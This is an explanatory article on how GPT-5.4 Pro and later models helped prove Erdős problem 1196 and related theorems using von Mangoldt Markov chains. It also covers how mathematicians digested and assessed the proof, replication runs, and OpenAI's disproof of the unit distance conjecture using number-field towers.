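The right-hand side approaches 1 as x grows, which proves the conjecture. The convergence is slow, and the term 2γ/log x is still about 0.08 when x is a million. Sothanaphan, working with GPT, analysed a variant of the argument and halved this term to γ/log x.

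### Why the factor of 1.781 disappears

The old and new arguments both use the fact that a chain meets a primitive set at most once, but they differ in how evenly their chains visit the numbers. For example, 1,024 (2¹⁰) and 1,018 (2 × 509) are almost the same size and contribute almost the same amount to an Erdős sum. The older chain visits 1,024 with a probability nearly seven times its contribution, but visits 1,018 with a probability only about 0.62 times its contribution. The upper bound on f(A) depends on the numbers with the lowest ratio of probability to contribution. For large numbers with one dominant prime factor, this ratio falls to about 0.56, which is 1/e^γ, so the older method can give a bound no better than about 1.781.

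The von Mangoldt chain visits 1,024 and 1,018 each with a probability about 0.86 times the number's contribution to the sum. This ratio depends only on the number's size and approaches 1 as the number grows, so the chain doesn't visit any kind of large number too rarely relative to its contribution.

Replacing the fixed rule with a random one isn't enough to achieve this. For example, the proof fails for a chain that removes one prime at a time, though such a chain might seem more natural. It would divide 12 by 2 with probability 0.558, because 2 occurs twice, and by 3 with probability 0.442. A contributor to the discussion on Bloom's page worked out an invariant weight for this chain. It contains an extra factor of 1/v! for every prime that occurs v times, so for 1,024, which is 2^10, the weight is divided by 10!, or 3,628,800. The weight is then far from 1/(n log n), which breaks the last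 step of the proof.

With the von Mangoldt chain, the invariance equation involves the factorization of q but not of n, so a weight that depends only on the size of n can satisfy it. Others in the discussion thought the one-prime chain should also have a smoother invariant weight, but probably one without a neat formula.

### The same proof as a flow, and as a growing number

The joint paper also gives a version of the argument without probabilities. In this version, a flow of Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)) runs from each number nq down to n. The total flow out of each n is then exactly 1/(n log n). The total flow into n is the same except for an error of order 1/(n log² n), and these errors add up to about 1/log x over all numbers above x.

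For a primitive set A of numbers above x, consider the region of all divisors of its members that are at least x. No proper multiple of a member of A lies in this region, since it would divide another member. All flow into members of A therefore comes from outside the region, and it totals nearly f(A). Flow can leave the region only by dropping below x. The total flow from numbers above x to those below it is 1 + O(1/log x), by another of Mertens's theorems. Almost all the flow that enters the region must leave it, so f(A) is at most 1 + O(1/log x).

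The formula for ν(n) also has a direct explanation. For each s greater than 1, one can choose a random whole number that equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s) nˢ). This number is usually huge when s is close to 1 and almost always 1 when s is large. One can link the choices for all s so that, as s increases, the number changes only by losing factors. When it equals n, it changes at rate log n and becomes n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, as in the von Mangoldt chain. Multiplying the probability of being at n by the rate of leaving it, then integrating over s, gives the probability of ever visiting n, which is ν(n).

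As s decreases from large values to 1, the process builds a random number by multiplying in prime powers. Tao suggests on his blog, What's new, that the process may be the start of a "developmental anatomy of integers", which would study how a number acquires its prime factors over time instead of treating the factors as fixed.

### Other theorems from the same method

Bloom's problem 1217, also from 1966, is about long divisibility chains inside a set. The numbers up to x have an Erdős sum of about log log x, so one can measure a set A by Δ, the fraction of that total that its members up to x reach for arbitrarily large x. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi proved that if Δ is positive, A contains an infinite divisibility chain with at least about (Δ/e^γ) log log x members up to x, for arbitrarily large x. They conjectured that the factor e^γ was unnecessary.

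The upward von Mangoldt chain removes it. The chain visits each large n with probability close to 1/(n log n), so the average number of members of A that it meets up to x is about Δ log log x. For each x, some chain must meet at least the average number. But a single infinite chain has to work for arbitrarily large x, and the best chain might differ from one x to another. The joint paper solves this by showing that the number of visits is rarely far above its average.

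The method also gives a short proof of Lichtman's theorem that the primes have the largest Erdős sum of any primitive set. This time the downward chain stops when it reaches a prime, which requires a small change to its probabilities at powers of primes. The weight 1/(n log n) is only sub-invariant under this chain, meaning that the amount arriving at n in one step is at most 1/(n log n). The chain can still be reversed, provided that the upward version may sometimes end instead of moving on. If the upward chains start with an amount 1/(p log p) at each prime p, the amount that passes through each n is exactly 1/(n log n). Each chain meets a primitive set A at most once, so f(A) is at most the total starting amount, which is the Erdős sum of the primes.

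Lichtman had proved the stronger result that, for any odd prime p, the set {p} has the largest sum among primitive sets whose members all have p as their smallest prime factor. Mathematicians call a prime with this property Erdős-strong. The question remained open for 2, the one small prime for which a key inequality in the older method fails. The joint paper proves that 2 is also Erdős-strong by showing that a primitive set of even numbers has a sum of at most 1/(2 log 2), about 0.721, which is the value for {2}.

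William Banks and Greg Martin had proposed a conjecture that specialists came to see as a master theorem for the subject, although it is false in general. The conjecture is that if every member of a primitive set has at least k prime factors, all from a chosen collection of primes, then the set's sum is at most the sum for all numbers with exactly k prime factors, all from that collection. When k = 1 and the collection contains every prime, this means that the primes have the largest sum. With the same collection, the conjecture fails for k = 6, because the numbers with exactly seven prime factors form a primitive set with a larger sum than the numbers with exactly six.

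The joint paper proves the conjecture for collections of odd primes. The chain in this proof removes one prime at a time, so it can't skip the numbers with exactly k prime factors, and it gives each prime p an extra weight of p/(p − 2). This weight is undefined for p = 2, so the proof can't include even numbers. The theorem implies that the sums for odd numbers with exactly k prime factors never rise as k grows. Padhi later showed that they fall at every step and worked out how fast they approach their limit of 1/2, using Claude Opus 5 to help develop and check the proofs.

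The odd theorem leads to a second proof of problem 1196. The proof groups the members of a primitive set by how many factors of 2 they have. Dividing every member with exactly j factors of 2 by 2ʲ gives an odd primitive set, and the group's sum is at most 1/2ʲ times the sum for that odd set. Members with fewer than k odd prime factors contribute almost nothing when x is large enough. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, the remaining members contribute at most twice the largest sum that the theorem allows. That bound approaches 2 × 1/2 = 1 as k grows.

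Przemek Chojecki used the method on problem 858, in which A is a set of numbers up to N that satisfies a weaker condition than being primitive. A member a may divide another member b as long as b/a has a prime factor no larger than a. The problem is to find the largest possible sum of 1/n over A, which is about 0.619 log N when N is large, according to Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858*. A suitable flow, with a single pipe leading down from each number, identifies the best set. This set consists essentially of the numbers above N^0.28 whose pipe leads to a number below N^0.28.

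### What the AI and the people contributed

The AI's share differed from result to result.

| Result | Status before April 2026 | Contribution of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1196 | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof on its own |
| Problem 1217 | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof in a similar run |
| Problem 164 | Proved by Lichtman in 2022 | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted with the new proof; people contributed the downward chain and suggested two key estimates |
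| 2 is Erdős-strong | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped with the proof |
| Odd Banks–Martin conjecture | Open | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted with the first proof |
| Problem 858 | Open | Chojecki worked back and forth with several copies of GPT-5.4 Pro |

People contributed only the prompt to the first proof of problem 1196, but they did much of the work of making it understandable. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then shortened the proof. The description in terms of Markov chains also came afterwards. Tao writes on What's new that the AI-assisted proofs uncovered the key innovation, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". People wrote and reviewed the final proofs in the joint paper, using the AI's versions as starting points where helpful. They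 also had ChatGPT search the literature, proofread the text and suggest additional remarks, some of which they discarded.

Applying the method was not always automatic. Chojecki could not get the result for problem 858 from one prompt, and he called his first write-up messy. A reader had more confidence in the shorter version that followed but still thought he was rushing.

Tao divides solving a problem into proof generation, proof verification, and proof digestion, which means turning the proof into an account that people understand and can connect to other work. For problem 1196, he writes, AI tools made the first two extremely rapid, and a Lean proof soon followed. Digestion was slower and still needed experts' attention. The effort to understand the model's proof also produced new mathematics, including the link to Erdős's 1935 argument and several of the further theorems.

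### Where the method stops

The von Mangoldt chain can jump over a primitive set. For example, it can go straight from 12 to 3 without visiting any number that has exactly two prime factors. The proof of problem 1196 still works because it only needs the chain to meet a primitive set at most once, but the jumps may prevent a sharper estimate. The best known examples, the sets of numbers with exactly k prime factors, give sums that fall short of 1 by an amount that shrinks roughly like k²/2ᵏ. The smallest member of each set is 2ᵏ, so the proven bound still allows an excess over 1 of order 1/k, which is far larger. The joint paper conjectures that the true excess is smaller than this bound allows, but adds that this chain may not be the right tool for proving it.

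The method also reproves an inequality of Rudolf Ahlswede, Levon Khachatrian and Sárközy about the sum of 1/a, without the logarithm, over the members of a primitive set in a given range. Felix Behrend's 1935 theorem is a special case: for the members up to N, this sum is at most a constant times log N/√(log log N). The chain argument loses constant factors at several steps, so it proves a bound of this form but does not give the best possible constant.

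The chain method is harder to apply to Bloom's problem 143, which extends the question to real numbers and requires that no member of the set be within 1 of a whole-number multiple of another. Erdős asked whether the sum of 1/(x log x) must still be finite. The method relies on the fact that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. Near-multiples don't have this property. For example, 20.9 is within 1 of twice 10, and 42.7 is within 1 of twice 20.9, but 42.7 is not within 1 of any multiple of 10. A sequence of such near-multiples could therefore contain more than one member of a permitted set, and nobody has found another kind of chain to replace it.

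## How the model found the proof, and how new the strategy was

Price sometimes gave Erdős problems to the model to see what it would come up with, and problem 1196 was one of them. "I didn't know what the problem was," he told Scientific American. A reader copied his prompt into the discussion below pr337h4m's post *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. In it, Price told GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet, presented the problem as a test of how well it could write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asked for a full proof or disproof. He ended with a reminder that the argument might need creative elements. He suggested no method and did not mention that the problem was open. Price and Barreto had learned from GPT-5.2 that a model made little progress once it knew a problem was open.

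The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds. It then took about 30 more minutes to turn its answer into a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes Lichtman as calling the argument "a Book Proof", after "The Book", Erdős's name for the book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. But Lichtman found the raw output poor. Tao says AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivialities and hurries past the newest part of the argument, or even obscures it.

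### What the published reasoning shows

A contributor to Bloom's page on the problem described the summary of the model's chain of thought that is included in the shared chat. Early on, the model arrived at a random divisibility chain that visits each number with a chosen probability, which is essentially how the final proof works. About halfway through, it seemed to abandon this approach. It tried quite different directions and at one point began looking for counterexamples, which was reasonable because the prompt allowed for a disproof. Then it returned to random chains, but with weights closer to those of the older method, which always divides by the largest prime factor.

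The von Mangoldt function, which supplies the probabilities in the finished proof, does not appear in the summary. The contributor called the process chaotic and full of dead ends, but added that many mathematicians' early thoughts about a problem would look much the same.

The summary therefore leaves out the decisive step. It also gives little sign of how the model chose between its ideas, and doesn't explain why it kept this one when it dropped most of what it tried. A later comment on the page points out that solving a problem requires having the right idea, recognizing it among many bad ones, and keeping it.

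A computer scientist continued the chat and asked the model to explain how it had reached its solution. The resulting analysis suggested that the model had kept the successful approach because its defects were easier to repair. Each doubt about it led to a small check, which the approach passed, while a rival approach that used only primes kept running into the same obstacle. The questioning did not reveal when the von Mangoldt function first came up. A model's later account of its reasoning is also weak evidence, because it is new text and may be a plausible reconstruction.

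Another contributor tried to work out, with the help of GPT-5.4 Thinking, how someone could arrive at the function without a flash of inspiration. Suppose a chain moves from n to n/q with probability w(q)/C(n). Here w is a weight still to be chosen, and C(n) is the sum of w(q) over all divisors q of n greater than 1, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof works if the amount 1/(m log m) at each number m is at least as large as the amount that arrives there in one step. After some rearranging, this condition becomes

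log m × Σ w(q)/(q log(mq) C(mq)) ≤ 1, added up over all q greater than 1.

The sum is hard to control if C(mq) depends on the prime factors of mq in a complicated way. The formula already contains log(mq), so C(n) = log n is the obvious choice to try.

That choice determines w completely. The only divisor of 2 greater than 1 is 2 itself, so w(2) = log 2, and likewise w(3) = log 3. For n = 4, w(2) + w(4) must equal log 4, so w(4) = log 2. For n = 6, w(2) + w(3) + w(6) must equal log 6, but w(2) + w(3) is already log 6, so w(6) = 0. Continuing in this way produces the von Mangoldt function. The contributor, who already knew the answer, admitted that these reasons were rather ad hoc. Still, they show that the step from a random chain to the von Mangoldt function can be short.

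### Was it luck?

By then, people had tried AI models on Erdős problems thousands of times, and mostly the successes became known. If each of a thousand attempts has a one in a thousand chance of finding the right idea, about one will succeed, and anyone who sees only that one may mistake it for insight. A contributor to Bloom's page suggested that this survivor bias might explain why the chain of thought seemed to have no coherent strategy: perhaps there was none, and the model was "throwing things repeatedly at the wall and seeing what sticks". Tao similarly complains that public evidence on AI and mathematics often leaves out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help.

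The contributor proposed running the model on problem 1196 again without internet access, announcing the experiment beforehand and reporting the results whatever they were. The research consultancy Arb Research then shared ten separate runs of GPT-5.4 Pro with Tao, who described them on Bloom's page after a quick reading. Eight runs produced a claimed proof, and the other two ended with only a statement that the conjecture was plausible.

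Nine of the ten runs took between 37 and 67 minutes. The tenth stopped after about two minutes without a proof, and Gavin Leech of Arb Research thought it might have malfunctioned. The other run without a proof lasted 65 minutes, so it did not fail for lack of time. The two runs without a proof produced the longest answers.

Almost all the runs used a random chain, and many used the name "Lubell method" for this, after a mathematician whose 1966 argument has the same form. Several reached the exact inequality that the weights ν(a) of a primitive set's members add up to at most 1. None of them highlighted the von Mangoldt process, though a construction with random clocks shows that it wasn't necessarily absent.

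According to the joint paper, this construction is implicit in several of the Arb proofs. Each prime p has a numbered sequence of clocks, and each clock rings once, at a random time, at rate log p. At any moment, the number has as many factors of p as there are clocks before the lowest-numbered one that has rung. When the number is 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, the first two clocks for 2 and the first clock for 3 have yet to ring. If the second clock for 2 rings next, one factor of 2 disappears and the number becomes 6. If the first clock for 2 rings next, both factors of 2 disappear and it becomes 3. If the first clock for 3 rings next, it becomes 4. The rates are log 2, log 2 and log 3, so the probabilities are 0.279, 0.279 and 0.442, the same as in the von Mangoldt chain. Some runs used a variant that changes one prime factor at a time and visits the numbers slightly less evenly.

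These results are hard to reconcile with a one in a thousand chance. Even if each run had a 50% chance of success, eight or more successes in ten would happen only about 5% of the time. The count of eight is based on claims in the runs' outputs and a quick reading, and experts had accepted only 63 of the 212 solutions to other Erdős problems that passed Aletheia's own checks. But the joint paper refers to several of the Arb outputs as proofs of the theorem, so at least those successes are supported by more than the outputs' own claims.

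Earlier in the discussion, a contributor had called the AI "lucky" to have found the one approach that worked, because a chain that removes single primes seemed to fail. The Arb runs also make such luck less likely, since they reached the result by several variations of the same idea.

The runs were instructed not to search the internet, but their access was not blocked, so one of them could in principle have looked up the April proof. But a run that had copied it would probably have featured the von Mangoldt chain, and none did.

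Specialists have found no earlier proof in the literature, and the case for originality depends on that. The ten runs are not further evidence of originality, because they all used the same model, which would also produce a proof repeatedly if it had memorized it in training. The runs also do not show how often GPT-5.4 Pro would solve other open problems, because Arb Research chose this one after the model had already solved it.

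Readers of pr337h4m's post made their own attempts, which add little. Two got answers from the newer GPT-5.5 Pro after 17 and 20 minutes, but the April proof was already public, and one reader could not tell whether the answer was right. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) describes a more careful test on a different problem. The model had no web search and predated the first public proof, and all the intermediate outputs are available. Some of the proofs differed substantially from every published one.

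Measuring how often models succeed requires choosing the problems in advance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, does this in its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark and reports the results for every problem. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. GPT-6 Astra, a later and stronger model than GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 3% of the 68 problems, and the other models solved none. So it would be a mistake to take the eight successes out of ten on problem 1196 as typical.

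### Old parts and a new combination

The random-chain argument dates from 1966, the year Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi posed the problem. David Lubell used it that year in a short proof of Emanuel Sperner's 1928 theorem, which gives the largest number of subsets one can choose from a finite set so that none contains another.

The same argument works for the divisors of 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, because each divisor corresponds to a subset of those four primes. A chain starts at 210 and removes the primes one at a time in random order. It passes through exactly one of the six divisors that have two prime factors, so it visits each of them with probability 1/6. It visits every other divisor with probability at least 1/4. The chain contains at most one member of a primitive set, so the probabilities for the set's members add up to at most 1. Each probability is at least 1/6, so the set can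 contain at most six divisors of 210. The set {6, 10, 14, 15, 21, 35} reaches that limit. The joint paper describes its arguments as generalizations of Lubell's.

A proof of this kind had to exist if the conjecture was true. Tao explains on What's new that whenever a bound holds for all primitive sets, some random choice of divisibility chains is enough to prove it. This follows from a 1986 theorem of Richard Stanley and the duality of linear programming, which pairs a maximization problem with a minimization problem. Here the first is to find the primitive set with the largest sum, and the second is to visit every number often enough using as few chains as possible. Duality guarantees that a suitable random chain exists but doesn't identify it, so the difficulty was finding one simple enough to calculate with.

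The von Mangoldt function was not new either. Its divisor identity is a standard way of expressing that every whole number has a unique factorization into primes. Erdős's 1935 argument on the same problem had even used a divisibility chain implicitly, the one that always divides by the largest prime factor. But nobody had described that argument as a Markov chain, and people saw the connection only in retrospect.

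The new part of the strategy was the combination of a chain like Lubell's, running through the whole numbers, with probabilities that come from the von Mangoldt function. According to the joint paper, earlier work since 1935 "seems to have overlooked" this method.

### Where the earlier attempts went wrong

Tao told Scientific American that those who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Everyone had followed a standard sequence of opening moves. He thought the problem might have been easier than expected and that there had been "some kind of mental block". Lichtman made the same point with his comparison to a neglected chess opening.

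Published accounts disagree about where earlier attempts went wrong. Castelvecchi, citing commenters on various platforms, writes that earlier solvers had restated the problem in terms of probability, whereas GPT solved it as originally stated. Physics World attributes the probabilistic version to Erdős himself, but the question he and his colleagues posed is about a sum over a set of numbers and does not mention probability. Castelvecchi's account also seems to conflict with the published proof, which is built on a Markov chain, a random process.

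Lichtman had written on X that earlier work moved from analysis to probability, whereas GPT's proof used the terms of analysis throughout. That describes the wording of the raw proof, and people introduced the terminology of Markov chains when they rewrote it. But the contrast is misleading as an account of the ideas. The summary of the model's reasoning contains a random chain from early on, and so do nearly all the Arb runs. Castelvecchi also reports Tao's remark that the solution implicitly linked numbers with probability.

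After reading those runs, Tao offered a different explanation on Bloom's page. He wrote that earlier work had begun by moving the problem to a continuous setting, while the AI stayed with discrete mathematics, which deals with separate objects such as whole numbers. Another contributor objected that Erdős's 1935 proof is itself discrete, because it sorts the numbers up to some limit into separate groups, one for each member of the primitive set. Lichtman's later argument builds on that proof and also seems discrete. The contributor wrote that the old approach was, if anything, too discrete, since it sorted numbers into groups when it should have given them varying weights.

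Tao then corrected his description, saying he had meant to contrast "Archimedean" information, which is about a number's size, with "arithmetic" information, which is about its prime factors. The earlier proofs mainly kept track of a number's size and only the largest of its prime factors, whereas the von Mangoldt methods keep track of all of them.

The numbers 29,952 and 30,030 are almost the same size, and both have 13 as their largest prime factor, so the older chain divides both by 13 and visits them with nearly equal probability. But 30,030 is the product of six different primes, while 29,952 is 2⁸ × 3² × 13, so the von Mangoldt chain has six possible steps from 30,030 and eleven from 29,952. Its steps depend on every prime factor, but the probability that it visits a number depends only on the number's size, as the proof requires.

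An older result shows why using the largest prime factor alone was not enough. Call a set L-primitive if no member lies on the largest-prime chain of another. This is a weaker condition than being primitive. For example, {3, 6} is L-primitive because the chain from 6 goes to 2 and then to 1, without passing through 3. Erdős's 1935 proof works for all L-primitive sets. But Lichtman had shown that the best possible limit for such sets of large numbers is about 1.781, so no argument that also covers them could reach 1. The joint paper notes that, in retrospect, this helps explain why it is useful to replace the older chain.

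Lichtman agreed with Tao's corrected description. Lichtman's old plan to use the k largest prime factors would perhaps have captured all the arithmetic information in the limit. He had periodically asked researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about the optimization problem this plan led to, with mixed results for small k. The proof Price obtained avoided that problem.

### How original the strategy was

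The proof applied Lubell's argument, a tool from combinatorics, to a problem in number theory. Transferring a tool from another subfield is the third step on the scale from rediscovery to the invention of a concept.

A technique that is standard in one field can be unknown in a neighbouring one. Random chains are standard in combinatorics, but the specialists on primitive sets had spent decades following a different route. The proof of problem 728, by contrast, adapted a method that Pomerance had used on closely related questions. One could still argue for ranking the random-chain strategy lower for novelty, because the divisors of 210 show how little adapting it needs. It also came up in run after run, so it seems to have been a natural thing for GPT-5.4 Pro to try.

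There is also a case for the highest step, because the von Mangoldt chain is a new mathematical object that has since proved useful on other problems. Tao wrote on Bloom's page that the work revealed a connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes. The Decoder reports that, in his view, this would be a contribution "well beyond the solution of this particular Erdos problem". But people, not the model, later presented the chain as a concept and developed a theory from it. François Charton of AxiomMath, a start-up that develops AI for mathematics, told Physics World that theory building was still "completely out of reach" for AI.

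Some of the praise came from people with ties to OpenAI. Barreto, who called the use of Markov chains a creative step that people had overlooked, said he would soon join the company, and Alexeev, one of the joint paper's eight authors, works there. But Tao and Lichtman also saw something new in the proof, and the theorems that followed from it are better evidence than praise. Litt's verdict of "reasonably interesting" is compatible with this, because a new strategy need not solve an important problem. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes OpenAI's unit distance result, not this proof, as the first historically significant AI proof. Tao called the proof of problem 1196 a nice achievement but told Scientific American that its long-term significance was not yet clear.

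### Generation, verification and digestion

The model generated the proof in 80 minutes, but eight people needed three weeks to produce the first version of their explanation. Tao calls this kind of work "digestion".

Verification kept getting faster. When Tao announced the joint paper in early May, two of its six main theorems had Lean proofs. By June, an AI system described in *LeanMarathon* (2026) had formalized the results on problems 1196, 164 and 1217. But *From Solvers to Research* notes that a proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof against the formal statement it receives, which doesn't establish whether the strategy is historically new.

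People could judge that this strategy was new only after they had extracted the idea from a badly written text, recognized Lubell's argument in it and worked out what Erdős had done differently in 1935. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes this work as rebuilding by hand a line of thought that others could follow, which had to happen before anyone could assess the result's value.

Such work takes time. After the solution of problem 1196 and the release of GPT-5.5, nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions to Erdős problems were waiting for someone to assess them, up from one or two at a time before. Tao saw this as an early sign that mathematics was moving from an era of proof scarcity to one of proof abundance.

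In August, Tao extended the three stages to five. After a proof is generated and verified, someone has to write it up clearly, other mathematicians have to accept and digest it, and finally the result has to enter the textbooks. He warned that AI could make the writing too smooth. When people write a proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often shows where they struggled, so readers know where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy is hard to learn from, even though it is pleasant to read.

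Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable, because it is when mathematicians find the right proof of a result rather than just the first one. Problem 1196 is partway through this stage. The joint paper replaced the model's text with a clearer proof within weeks, and Chojecki and Padhi have since built on its ideas.

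## May 2026: number theory applied to the unit distance problem

In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196 by applying a tool from combinatorics to whole numbers. On 20 May, OpenAI announced a result in which a model applied number theory to a question about points in the plane. Nine mathematicians from outside the company checked the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from each author.

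The question is number 90 in Bloom's catalogue. Erdős returned to it many times and offered $300, later $500, for a proof or a disproof. On 16 April Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, because the easy AI solutions had led some people to think all of Erdős's questions were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

### Counting pairs at distance 1

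The unit distance problem concerns the number of pairs of points exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. A row of n points with spacing 1 has n − 1 such pairs. With the same spacing, a 3 × 3 grid has 9 points and 12 pairs, six horizontal and six vertical, and a large square grid of n points has nearly 2n pairs.

A square grid can have more pairs of points at distance 1 if its spacing is smaller than 1. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) uses a 23 × 23 grid as an example. Its 529 points form 1,012 pairs at distance 1 when the spacing is 1. If the spacing is 1/√5 instead, direct neighbours are too close together to count, but points a chess knight's move apart are at distance 1, because 1² + 2² = 5, and there are 1,848 such pairs. With spacing 1/√65 there are 2,536, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

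For large n, Erdős chose the spacing so that the number under the root was a sum of two squares in very many ways. This gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. Log log n grows without limit but extremely slowly, so the exponent falls slowly towards 1. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does essentially better. The usual, slightly weaker form of the conjecture is that the number of pairs is at most n^(1 + o(1)). This would rule out any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, once n is large enough.

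The proven upper bounds were much higher. Two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so any two points of the set share at most two neighbours at distance 1. This alone limits the number of pairs to the order of n^(3/2). Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the bound to the order of n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved that exponent since. Tao gives one reason in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on What's new. If a parabola replaces the unit circle, n^(4/3) is the correct answer, so any improvement has to use a property of circles that parabolas don't share.

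Most specialists believed the conjecture. Part of the evidence came from other ways of measuring distance in the plane, for which the "circle" of radius 1 has a different shape. Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved that for most of these the number of pairs is at most of the order of n log n. Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, an entry in a collection of problems for formalization, gives this as one reason people thought Erdős was right, but ordinary distance turned out to be an exception.

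### How factorization produces equal distances

The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Each one corresponds to the point (a, b) on a square grid. The squared distance from 0 to this point is a² + b², which equals (a + bi)(a − bi), the product of the number and its conjugate. Each grid point at distance √m from 0 therefore corresponds to a way of writing m as the product of a Gaussian integer and its conjugate.

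For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Since 65 = 5 × 13, multiplying one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and the conjugates of both. These four numbers and their multiples by i, −1 and −i are the 16 grid points at distance √65 from 0. Every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 splits into a conjugate pair like this, and including another such prime in the product doubles the number of points.

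But using more primes also makes the distances longer, so the grid has to be larger. In Tao's rough calculation, t primes of size about T require a grid of about n = T^t points, where each point has about 2^t neighbours at the chosen distance. Since 2^t equals n^(log 2/log T), the number of pairs is about n^(1 + log 2/log T). A larger grid requires more primes, and because there are only finitely many small ones, T has to grow. The gain in the exponent then shrinks towards zero, as in Erdős's bound.

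### Using the same primes again

The counterexample avoids this shortage by using number fields in which one prime splits into many factors. A number field consists of the fractions, the solutions of one or more chosen polynomial equations, and every number that can be made from these by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. Adding i to the fractions gives a field of degree 2, whose members are a + bi. Adding √3 as well gives a field of degree 4, whose members are a + bi + c√3 + di√3. Every number field has its own "integers"; in the field of degree 2 above, these are the Gaussian integers.

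In the field of degree 4, the prime 13 is not only (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) but also (1 + 2√3i)(1 − 2√3i), since 1 + 12 = 13. There are therefore four essentially different numbers at distance √13 from 0, compared with two among the Gaussian integers. Dividing such a number by its conjugate gives a number whose absolute value, or distance from 0, is exactly 1:

(3 + 2i)/(3 − 2i) = (5 + 12i)/13

(1 + 2√3i)/(1 − 2√3i) = (−11 + 4√3i)/13

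Adding either of these to a point moves it by exactly 1.

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the paper with the full proof, works in fields of degree 2f. Each is made by adding i to a field of degree f whose defining equations have only real solutions. A suitable prime splits into f conjugate pairs of factors in the larger field, so t primes give 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair. In Tao's rough calculation, the number of points, n, becomes T^(tf), and each point has about 2^(tf) neighbours. The exponent of n in the number of unit distances is still 1 + log 2/log T, but n can now grow by increasing f while the primes stay the same. This keeps T fixed, so the exponent stays at a fixed value above 1.

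### From many dimensions to the plane

In fields of higher degree, the integers no longer form a grid in the plane. For example, 2 − √3 is about 0.27, and all its powers are also integers of the field, so infinitely many integers lie close to 0. Swapping √3 and −√3 turns 2 − √3 into 2 + √3, about 3.73, whose powers grow quickly. Each number and its swapped version together give two complex coordinates, which describe a point in four-dimensional space, where the integers are evenly spaced again. In the same way, a field of degree 2f needs f complex coordinates, and its integers form a lattice, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a grid.

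The proof uses a version of this lattice that also includes fractions with one fixed denominator, like the 13 above. It keeps the lattice points for which every coordinate lies in a disc of radius R. In the fields that OpenAI's model chose, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding such a number moves every coordinate by a distance of 1, so if R is large, most of each disc overlaps with its shifted copy. The small losses compound over the f coordinates, but with a large enough R they cancel only part of the gain from so many shifts. An averaging argument shows that the lattice can be positioned so that enough pairs have both points inside the discs.

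Keeping only the first coordinate of every point then gives a set in the plane. No two points land in the same place, because a nonzero number of the field can't have 0 as a coordinate. Two points that differed by one of the shifts are now 1 apart. The set has n points, where n is at most e^(Bf), and a point has on average at least e^(γf/2) neighbours at distance 1. Since B and γ don't depend on f, this average is at least n^(γ/(2B)), a fixed power of n.

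### Why the fields form a tower

The argument works only if γ is positive, and it may not be, because factorization can fail to be unique. In the field with √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Mathematicians restore uniqueness by factoring into objects called ideals, but not every ideal corresponds to a single number. Ideals fall into h classes, where h is a finite number called the class number. If two ideals are in the same class, their quotient does correspond to a number. Some class must contain at least 2^(tf)/h of the 2^(tf) combinations, so the method still produces many shifts if h is much smaller than 2^(tf).

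The field's discriminant, which measures how thinly its integers are spread through the lattice, gives a bound on h. The proof requires infinitely many fields whose discriminant is at most a fixed number raised to the power of the degree. Adding one square root after another raises the degree, but it makes the discriminant grow faster than this. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to find an infinite tower of fields, each containing the one below it, whose discriminants stay within this limit.

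Such a tower goes on forever exactly when the group of its symmetries is infinite. The group's generators are basic symmetries from which one can build all the others, and its relations are equations between them, for instance that carrying out a certain symmetry three times changes nothing. Golod and Shafarevich proved that, among the groups that occur here, a finite group with d generators needs more than d²/4 relations. The tower is therefore infinite if its group has d²/4 or fewer.

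The chosen primes must also split completely in every field of the tower, and forcing a prime to split this way adds relations. OpenAI's model began with a group whose number of relations exceeds d by at most a constant. It then forced about d²/100 primes to split, adding three relations for each. For large d the total is still below d²/4, so the tower remains infinite. The number of primes, and with it the logarithm of the gain per coordinate, grows like d². The logarithm of the loss from the class number grows no faster than d log d, so the gain exceeds the loss for large d.

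In a small example, Alon and colleagues start from the six primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 and force only 101 to split. The resulting group has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, just below the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25.

### How large the exponent is

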